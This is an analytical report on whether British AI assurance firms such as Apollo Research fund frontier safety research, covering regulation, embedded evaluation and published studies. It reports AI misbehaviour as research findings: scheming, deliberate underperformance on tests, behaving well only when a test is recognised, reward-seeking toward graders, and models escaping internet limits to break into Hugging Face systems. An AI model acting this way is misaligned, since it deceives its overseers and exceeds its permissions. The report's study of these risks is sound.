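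Their headline number was a 2024 forecast that the world market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which requires it to more than double every year on average. If Britain took 8.5% of that, its share of the cybersecurity market in 2022, its companies would earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year. The forecast came from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm that later put money into Apollo and so has an interest in the market's growth. The report gives the British share as an illustration and says that the exact return is difficult to predict.

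The category is also very wide. It includes automated alignment research and tools for seeing inside models, which could count as frontier safety research, but also templates for regulatory reporting, content moderation, and software that finds copied images. The market could reach its forecast size even if almost all the money went to products like the last three.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways offer one good reason to think that compliance can help research. They compare AI rules with national emissions standards, which drove investment in climate technology. A rule that requires developers to evaluate dangerous models creates buyers for better evaluations, which gives somebody a reason to invent them. This works only if the rule requires something that nobody can yet do well, because developers who can comply by completing a form will buy help with the form rather than better evaluations.

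They did not expect the market alone to pay for the early research. Most of these technologies did not yet exist at scale, demand for some was weak, and companies could not tell what future regulation would require. They therefore asked the government to introduce mandatory standards over three years, put £10 million into early research grants, and spend £50 million on prizes and other payments that depend on results. One suggested prize offered £10 million for methods that let an auditor confirm facts about a model without seeing private data. The plan would use public money to fund research that later becomes a business, which is nearly the reverse of a cross-subsidy.

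The report contains an argument against cross-subsidy. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected large firms such as Deloitte to avoid funding uncertain research, because the money would earn a more reliable return in their existing business. A firm with a steady compliance income can afford to fund research, but putting the money back into compliance work is safer.

### How much surplus a research team needs

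Suppose a London firm that sells bias audits and preparation for the EU AI Act wants to employ five frontier safety researchers. In 2025, Apollo advertised for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* in London at £100,000 to £200,000. At the midpoint, five salaries come to £750,000 a year, and employer's National Insurance adds about £109,000. Pensions, desks and recruitment might add another £150,000, and computing £200,000, which is modest for this kind of work. The team would cost roughly £1.2 million a year.

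The revenue the firm needs is the cost of the team divided by the profit margin and then by the share of profit that goes to research. Deltek's *Professional Services Benchmarks* reports an industry survey in which professional services firms had a 9.9% margin in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with a five-year average of 13.8%. The 30% margin is an invented figure for a mature software business that can sell another licence at little extra cost.

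| Profit margin | Revenue needed if all profit goes to research | If half does | If a quarter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | £12.1 million | £24.2 million | £48.5 million |
| 13.8% | £8.7 million | £17.4 million | £34.8 million |
| 30% | £4.0 million | £8.0 million | £16.0 million |

At £50,000 an audit, a firm would need to do about 240 audits a year to earn £12.1 million, and nothing would be left for the owners. DSIT's figures for gross value added suggest that the average specialised firm has revenue of less than £9 million. With ordinary consultancy margins, such a firm could not pay for the team in a year like 2025, and could barely do so in a better one. Paying for a single researcher is more realistic, since about £2.4 million of revenue would cover the £240,000 cost. Software firms look better placed, but young ones often make no surplus while they are growing.

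The share of profit that reaches research may matter more than the margin. Investors in a young company make money if it grows much larger, so they usually want any surplus spent on sales and product development. Supporters of safety start-ups admit this. Mawby and Landes write that money that should make a product safer goes instead to sales teams, salaries and metrics that attract investors. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* accepts that founders will concentrate on whatever their investors watch. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to put its purpose first, but its legal form does not require it to spend any fixed share of profit on research.

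Mawby and Landes suggest a slower route, in which the founders and early employees of a successful company become rich and give money to safety work. This could raise large sums, but it depends on what those people choose to do years later.

At least one firm outside Britain does seem to fund safety research from commercial income. AE Studio, an American consultancy, builds AI systems for corporate clients and, according to its job advertisement for an *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, uses its profits to fund alignment research. It has 160 staff and an alignment team of 25. According to another copy of the advertisement, AE Studio can choose to spend its profits this way because it has no outside investors. The research also has other funding, since the AI Alignment Foundation, the non-profit that AE Studio set up for it, lists AISI and Anthropic among its funders. AE Studio's income comes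 from general consulting, so it is not an example of compliance work paying for safety research.

According to its policy statement, *We are committed to transparency*, the American research non-profit FAR.AI charges AI developers for consulting and puts the income towards its charitable work, but limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of the total. The limit protects its independence, and means that at least 90% of its revenue has to come from other sources.

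Some investors also see a limit to what profit can fund. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund has invested in Apollo, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety need not conflict with profit, but he still wants public investment and sustained research into alignment and governance. Compliance firms would struggle to match the scale of existing grants. When the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project, a grant programme with public and private backers, it put the project's total support at £27 million. That would pay for the hypothetical five-person team for about 22 years. To raise the same sum from surplus at 2025 margins, compliance firms would need about £270 million of revenue, probably more than a third of what all 84 specialised firms earn in a year, and their owners would have to take no profit.

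## The view that frontier testing is itself becoming a compliance service

Critics of assurance firms and defenders of commercial income both treat compliance and frontier safety research as separate jobs, but according to a third view, the two are merging in the small part of the market that tests frontier models. Apollo Research started testing models to find out whether they would scheme. A developer may now pay for the same test because a law or a code of practice calls for an outside evaluation. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether Apollo sells research or compliance, because the same test can be both.

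Whether developers then buy difficult experiments or routine checks depends largely on the wording of the rules.

### What the EU code requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to only five to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced with the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can instead show by other adequate methods that it complies with the Act.

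Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Besides testing the model themselves, they must have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already understands well.** It must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from trivial differences. A new flagship model will rarely qualify.
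- **The developer looked early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator.** The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Small companies are not exempt, but they can ask for help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The second exception makes the supply of evaluators important, because a developer can release the model without an outside test if no qualified firm responds to the call. The listed qualifications cover expertise, security and confidentiality but not location, so a London firm can qualify.

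The code's access terms are fairly generous. Depending on the risk, evaluators may need to see the model's written reasoning and internal workings, or use a version with few safety restrictions. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The code's terms on publication are less generous. The outside evaluator's report goes to the AI Office as part of the developer's own report on the model, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and the public may see only a summary. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. They must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections do not clearly cover a firm hired before release, so its freedom to publish may depend on its contract.

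The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. The code's requirements for outside evaluation have not changed, but a developer that ignores them and does not meet its duties another way now runs a legal risk.

### American rules and the British gap

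Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect, by making its requirement law. The governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) summarises its main requirement as annual independent audits of developers' safety practices.

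The statute's wording is narrower than that summary suggests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each year they must also hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law. An auditor could probably do much of this audit with documents and interviews, without testing a model. The Illinois audit therefore looks like a compliance service, even though its subject is frontier risk.

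The federal measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord on AI safety signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the arrangement self-regulatory and lists independent audits among its main points. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

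Britain appears to have no binding equivalent. AISI tests frontier models, but the chairs of the EU drafting group said in 2025 that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". British firms that test frontier models therefore depend on foreign rules and on the wishes of mostly American developers.

The legal demand may also be small. If ten developers each released two models a year that needed outside testing for all four of the EU's risks, that would require 80 evaluations. If each took 20 business days, a team working 220 days a year could do 11, so seven or eight teams could do them all. Doubling the time to allow for preparation and reports would raise the number to about 15 teams. This could keep Apollo and a few competitors busy, but would create little work for the hundreds of other firms in the British assurance market.

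### Apollo's case for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research thinks the usual outside testing happens too late, even when it is legally mandated. Until recently, developers typically gave evaluators the final checkpoint, the version of a model they were about to release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators instead need to work inside AI companies with employee-level access.

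Developers use their models internally, often long before release. Before any outsider sees it, a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and on what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An outside tester who can only send questions to the model learns nothing about either.

The remaining problem is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, and may not mention its suspicion in its written reasoning. In one of its *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

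A recent incident supports the argument about timing. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the finished model could not have prevented this, because it would have come afterwards.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify before reporting publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplies the claims, which concern "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control:

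1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model had reasoned about it, somebody would have detected that reasoning.

An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Checking the first requires knowledge of the training process, and checking the third requires records of what the model did inside the company.

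Apollo would gain from this arrangement, since developers pay it for evaluations. But independent researchers have reached similar conclusions, and the first trials partly support them. In March 2026, one person from METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the attacks uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and had so many records to analyse that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

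Apollo's own trial is larger. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years, examining training, evaluations and internal use. Their access is "scoped", meaning that it has agreed limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, so a voluntary accord has already produced work that could be both compliance and research.

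### Whether a mandate would freeze the tests

Rules are easiest to enforce when everyone agrees on how to test for compliance, and there is no such agreement yet on frontier evaluation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identified assumptions behind safety evaluations, such as that evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that a test task is a good stand-in for the real danger, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They argued that many of these could not yet be well justified. They wanted regulators to make developers defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence was inadequate.

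Testing methods have improved since 2024, but models have also become more likely to recognise a test. According to Apollo Research, its chief executive's September 2026 testimony to the US Senate explained why tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. A test that worked on last year's model may therefore give false reassurance about this year's.

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed security certificate that covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. This is routine compliance work, but the checklist is useful because many attacks exploit well-known weaknesses. Scheming is harder to check for than old software because a model might hide it during an assessment, so a fixed list of tests for scheming would become outdated much faster than a fixed list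 of security controls.

The EU code seems designed to prevent some of this. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, try to prevent models from deceiving their testers, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. On paper, a developer that kept repeating the same tests would break the code. But officials can enforce this only if they know what the state of the art is. In 2025 the drafting group's chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also suggested revising the code about every two years, which is slow compared with the pace of new models.

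Outside evaluation can also become routine in another way, if the evaluator stops running experiments and only reviews the developer's. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes an assessment of worst-case risks in which outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods and evidence. They pointed out gaps, which OpenAI then addressed. OpenAI thought this was more productive in that case than having the experts run the tests themselves, and hopes to use the approach elsewhere when outside testing is impractical.

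Such reviews can be valuable, and Apollo's plan also involves checking a developer's claims. They differ in who chooses the claims and how far the evaluator can investigate them. Under Apollo's plan, the developer has to defend a claim that could embarrass it, such as that no model attempted subversion, and the evaluator can look for counterexamples. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may never examine such a claim.

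### What would make a mandated evaluation research

An evaluation can be research even if the law requires it. A mandated test for loss of control already concerns a frontier model and a severe risk. Four features of the job determine whether it also produces knowledge that others can check or use.

Novelty matters most in distinguishing research from compliance work. An evaluator doing research has the time and permission to design a new test when the old one looks unreliable, or to pursue an odd result outside the test plan. Running a standard set of questions on each new model is routine, however capable the model is. Bank inspectors work on site, see confidential records and can report bad news, but their inspections are seldom research.

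Depth of access limits what an evaluator can discover. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with staff. An evaluator with less access may still learn something new, but finding no problems is then weaker evidence that there are none.

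Freedom to publish is harder to arrange because much of the evidence is secret. A paper in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* suggests that a third party could examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion. This would make a developer's claim more credible, but other researchers would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the missing details affected the conclusions. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its pilot, which is a useful minimum.

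Finally, an evaluator must be able to report a negative result, including that the evidence is too weak to support the developer's claim. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, direct access to company boards, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. If funding can end after a bad report, the developer can accept that report and hire a different firm for the next model.

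## What the firms have published

Publications are a useful check on these views because anyone can read them. A firm that does frontier safety research should have published work that passes the three-part test: it concerns frontier models, addresses severe risks that grow with capability, and gives other people something to check or use. Firms that sell only compliance services have little reason to write such papers.

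Apollo Research clearly publishes frontier safety research. Holistic AI also publishes research, but the paper described below uses small models and is only partly about severe risks. Faculty is harder to judge by its publications because it mostly works for clients, who may keep the results private.

### Sorting the papers

Apollo Research's main list of papers, *Scheming research* on the company's website, had ten entries in September 2026. Only some are dated, but the order suggests that all ten are from 2025 or 2026. Two more works appear elsewhere on the site. One is a December 2026 paper on how training shapes a model's behaviour. The other is a joint study of how models act when they are aware of tests and oversight, which Apollo Research mentioned when it announced its pilot inside OpenAI.

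The count excludes policy reports, product announcements and posts on Apollo Research's *Our blog*. Since the start of 2025, the blog posts have been company news, a note on Senate testimony, and proposals for how outside evaluation should work.

The table has only one entry for Holistic AI, but the company may well have published other papers. The entry came from a search of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and that search matches subjects better than authors' names. The comparison does not cover Faculty or the smaller firms, so their absence from the table does not mean that they have published nothing.

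| Work | Concerns frontier models? | Addresses a severe risk? | Gives others a result or method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: training models not to scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: whether models try to please their graders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: how training makes some traits more common | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: how awareness of oversight changes behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: whether simpler tests predict scheming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
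| Apollo: whether more capable models scheme better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: Claude Sonnet 3.7's awareness of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo: forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Apollo: a way to split a network into simpler parts | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Apollo: why developers should keep models' reasoning readable | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Apollo: why scheming needs its own science | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
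| Apollo: why outsiders should assess training runs | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Holistic AI: steering a model from the inside | Probably not | Partly | Yes |

Seven of Apollo's 12 works meet all three conditions, and the other five are doubtful. Three of those five mainly argue for a position. Such papers can influence a field, and the one on readable reasoning had a broad group of co-authors, but they offer little that another researcher could test. The forecasting paper reports a result about general ability, which matters for severe risks only indirectly. The method for splitting up a network might one day help people find hidden goals in a model, but so might a lot of basic research on neural networks. The count could range from about seven to all 12, depending on how strictly one sorts the list.

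Apollo's policy reports would add further doubtful cases. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) mentions one on how AI companies govern the models they use internally, and a "playbook" on loss of control. Both concern frontier safety risks, but they are written to help governments and companies respond, and most of their value doesn't depend on a new finding.

In one of the seven clear cases, Apollo reported that its own precursor tests had limited power to predict how models did on its full scheming tests. Precursor tests measure simpler abilities that a model would need in order to scheme, such as reasoning about itself. The finding was awkward for Apollo because its 2024 assessment of GPT-4o had relied on tests of this general kind, including ones for self-awareness and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. A firm that only wanted to sell tests would have had little reason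 to publish this finding.

### Training models not to scheme

Apollo's best-known work of 2025 is a study with OpenAI on whether training can stop a model from scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the researchers used "covert actions" as a stand-in for scheming, meaning actions in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

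The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of written principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and raise the matter openly if it can't comply. The models learned to read these principles and reason about them before acting. The researchers hoped this would lead the models to apply the principles in new situations, whereas punishing a model for particular lies might only teach it to lie more carefully.

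To test this, other researchers used different methods to build situations unlike those in the training. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

However, the models had also become more likely to notice that they were being tested. To check whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the 30-fold improvement may therefore have come from the models noticing the tests, but nobody knows how much.

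OpenAI also measured the effect of the same training on a second, internal test made of conversations that resemble ordinary use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Deception on that test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because the methods differ, and does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is models' awareness of being tested. The smaller reduction is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to trust a model in daily use.

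OpenAI did most of the training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, and built training environments. It also received limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the length of the project, which it needed for the editing experiment. The study is frontier safety research, but Apollo could not have done it alone.

### Whether models try to please their graders

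The 2025 study did not settle why a model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Apollo and OpenAI, describes a way to find out.

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer wants the model to learn the task, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, and no ordinary test can distinguish them.

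The researchers separated them by changing what a model believes:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same task, in which the model has to break a promise to its supervisor in order to finish.

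A model that follows its developers should keep the promise in the first case and be more likely to break it in the second, while a model that follows the grader should do the opposite.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user.

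They ran the experiment on checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

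The documents did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because both mention honesty so often.

The researchers repeated the method with less dramatic matters of coding style, such as whether the grader prefers double quotation marks, and averaged the results of 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes the result more convincing, because that preference should have grown too if the later checkpoints had simply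 been better at absorbing documents. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

The researchers also used versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating ones. This part of the paper is easier to check than the o3 results that attracted attention, because anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss-120b and try the method on it, while outsiders can't obtain the o3 checkpoints.

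The paper qualifies as frontier safety research, even though o3 was no longer among the most capable models by July 2026, because its purpose is to learn how more training will affect later models. It also weakens the case for alignment evaluations, one of Apollo's services. A model that behaves in whatever way will get a grader's approval is likely to do well in such an evaluation, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, which supports its requests for closer access to AI companies. But the effect is large, and people without that interest can challenge the method.

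Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking, because pleasing the grader works across many kinds of task. Arguments like this are hard to test without a way to measure what training encourages. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, offers a mathematical framework for measuring it. The framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare rival explanations quantitatively. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and the others are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

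### Holistic AI's research on steering models

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) presents a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. All three authors list both University College London and Holistic AI, which Koshiyama co-founded, as affiliations. The work has no obvious connection with compliance.

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder translates those numbers into many separate "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature might be active when the model refuses a request, and another when it answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers can "steer" the model by strengthening certain features, but first they need to know which ones.

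CorrSteer chooses them by correlation. The model answers a set of questions, and for each feature the method records its strength, z, while the model writes each answer, along with a score, y, for whether the answer was right. It then calculates

r = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z) × Var(y))

which is close to 1 if the feature tends to be strong in right answers and weak in wrong ones. The method keeps features with high positive values. A feature might only happen to accompany success, so one version then strengthens each candidate and discards those that don't improve the results.

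CorrSteer steers the model by adding c × d to its internal state at each step of writing, where d is the direction that corresponds to the feature and c is the feature's average strength in successful answers. Earlier methods mostly chose features while the model was reading the question. They also needed either pairs of contrasting examples or a large store of recorded activity, and CorrSteer needs neither.

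The researchers tested CorrSteer mainly on Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, two small models that anyone can download. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the version that uses one feature from each layer raised Gemma's refusal rate from about 47% to 74% and barely changed how well it handled harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a general knowledge test, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. Ordinary retraining did equally well, but 41% of the answers it changed became wrong, compared with 21% for CorrSteer.

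The same version also lowered Gemma's average score on school mathematics problems from 54% to 40%, though scores varied widely between runs. The version that discards unhelpful features avoided most of that loss but refused fewer harmful requests. The HarmBench result comes from only 108 requests.

CorrSteer meets the condition that others can check or use the work. The code is online, the models are free, and the paper passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It is easier to check than Apollo's experiments on private versions of o3.

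CorrSteer is weaker on the other two conditions. Some of the harmful requests concern severe risks. In one, a user asks how to steal enriched uranium, and the steered model replies that it doesn't know and isn't a nuclear physicist. But refusal is only one of several applications in the paper, alongside general knowledge, bias and mathematics. Cho and colleagues used small models, which wouldn't matter if they were trying to learn something about frontier ones, but their aim was a better steering method for language models in general. The method could help make a frontier model safer if a developer with access to the model's internal workings used it. On balance, CorrSteer is good technical AI research that falls just outside frontier safety research.

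Some of Holistic AI's early papers are closer to what it sells. The company lists work from 2020 and 2021 on auditing, assurance processes, impact assessment and the EU's proposed AI law. Research on how to audit an algorithm can be original and useful even if it doesn't address scheming. Together with CorrSteer, these papers support the company's claim to have research roots. They also show that a lot of what such a firm can do is neither "frontier safety research" nor "compliance services".

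### Findings in developers' system cards

Developers publish the results of much of Apollo's testing in system cards, their reports on new models, so a list of papers misses them. Apollo lists 13 entries from February 2025 to July 2026, with nine for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment in the entry for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves 12 assessments.

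Some of them contain striking findings:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model that Apollo had studied before.
- A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on some tests, and showed strong signs of knowing that they were tests.
- GPT-5.3-Codex got nearly perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the human comparison group.
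- Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of awareness of testing that Apollo had observed.

These are new facts about severe risks in frontier models, but outsiders can rarely repeat the work, partly because Apollo often tests a version that the developer never releases. Counting all 12 assessments as papers would therefore overstate how much outsiders can check.

Several of the recent assessments also look fairly routine. Apollo found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 broadly comparable to other recent models, and found no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol carried a substantially higher risk than the models it compared them with. A developer needs to know this before a release. But comparing each model with recent ones can miss a gradual change, because each model can be slightly worse than the last without standing out.

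In May 2026, Apollo Research announced that evaluations had become its second priority, after research on how scheming arises, because tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It still considers regular evaluations necessary, since they show which behaviours recur across models and give researchers something to explain. This partly supports the view that frontier testing is becoming a routine service, but it also shows a firm putting more effort into research as that happens.

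### What a count of papers misses

Firms also keep some findings secret for good reasons. Under Apollo Research's publishing policy, every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff need a reason to make it more open. Apollo also removes sensitive details from what it publishes. A detailed account of how a model evades its monitors could help someone build a model that evades them better. Apollo has therefore probably done more research than its publications show, although withheld findings don't pass the three-part test.

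The public record of Apollo Research's evaluations may also have gaps. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, but its list of system cards has no entry for Google. The list may be incomplete, the results may have stayed private, or Apollo may not count Google as a major lab.

The problem is worse for firms that work mainly for clients. If Faculty tests a frontier model for AISI, the institute might publish the result under its own name or keep it confidential. A search of Faculty's website would miss the work either way. Anyone assessing Faculty's contribution to research on frontier risk would have to look for its staff in the author lists of other organisations' reports, and separate that work from the ordinary AI systems it builds for customers.

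The comparison firms would also need different treatment. Security testers such as Advai and Mindgard may report a flaw privately to the company concerned, or describe it in a short public notice, without writing a paper. Conjecture and Leap Labs started out in alignment and interpretability, where researchers normally publish, so a lack of recent papers from them would be more revealing. BSI mainly publishes standards, which can change how thousands of companies behave but usually record what experts already agree on. The large accountancy firms have reason to write mostly guidance for clients, which is unlikely to pass the test even when it is good.

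A count also doesn't reflect the size or quality of the work, or who did it. The table gives a short research note on one model the same weight as a joint study with more than 180 test environments. At least four of Apollo's seven clearest works had contributors from OpenAI, so part of the British firm's output came from a partnership with an American developer. Without OpenAI's cooperation, Apollo could still have tested publicly available models, but it could not have compared early and late versions of o3.

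### Whether other people use the research

If others use a paper, that is some evidence of its quality. Citations are not much help yet, because several of these papers are only months old and researchers often cite their own earlier work.

There is better evidence that AI developers use Apollo's work. OpenAI included the scheming tests from the 2025 study in a trial in which AI companies evaluated one another's models, and reported updated results for GPT-5. OpenAI was a partner in the study, so this is not an independent endorsement, but it could easily have stopped using the tests once the paper was out. Another good sign is that researchers at Anthropic and Redwood put their names to the framework in the December 2026 paper. They did not necessarily endorse Apollo's wider agenda, which the paper attributes to the Apollo authors alone.

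Apollo has also influenced policy research. Its chief governance officer, Charlotte Stix, led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Her role is stronger evidence of Apollo's influence than the praise in Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, because Apollo chose those quotations and two of the three people quoted are senior figures at OpenAI.

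The best outside evidence for CorrSteer is its acceptance by a major conference. Conference reviewers judge whether a method is new and whether the experiments support the claims, and they have no stake in Holistic AI's sales. Their approval is a good reason to take the company's researchers seriously, but customers can't use it to judge the quality of the company's audits.

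## Whom the firms hire

Faculty can keep its client work private, but it still has to advertise for staff, so recruitment is useful evidence where there are no publications. A firm that mainly does frontier safety research needs people who can design experiments on large models, while a compliance business needs people who know the rules and salespeople who can find customers.

Job adverts are better evidence of a firm's plans than of its current staff, because some stay open for months and one advert can lead to several hires or none.

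### Counting the vacancies

Apollo and Faculty have advertised enough jobs for a rough comparison. *Apolloresearch*, on the job site Jobera, listed 13 Apollo vacancies on 3 June 2026. *Faculty (faculty.ai)*, on Built In London, listed 20 Faculty vacancies on 23 October 2026. The comparison counts each advert once, under its main duties.

| Main duties | Apollo, June 2026 | Faculty, October 2026 |
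|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and testing, including software for it | 5 (38%) | 4 (20%) |
| Other engineering and data science | 4 (31%) | 10 (50%) |
| Policy research | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Managing clients and winning business | 0 | 4 (20%) |
| Finance, legal, staffing and training | 3 (23%) | 2 (10%) |

Faculty and Apollo differ most in hiring for client work. Faculty wanted one person to win larger contracts from telecoms and media companies, for example, and another to run education projects and develop sales. Apollo had no such vacancy in June. Most of Faculty's technical recruits would also work for clients, building systems for drug companies, retailers and others.

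*Faculty Jobs*, a third-party listing from February 2026, included 41 vacancies at Faculty. Five (12%) concerned AI safety or assurance, and nine were for work with defence clients. The shorter October list had a higher share of safety adverts but only four of them, so the two lists are not evidence that the safety team was growing.

Holistic AI's careers page had no individual vacancies to count. The company did say that it was hiring in "Engineering, product, sales and more".

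### Apollo's researchers and product engineers

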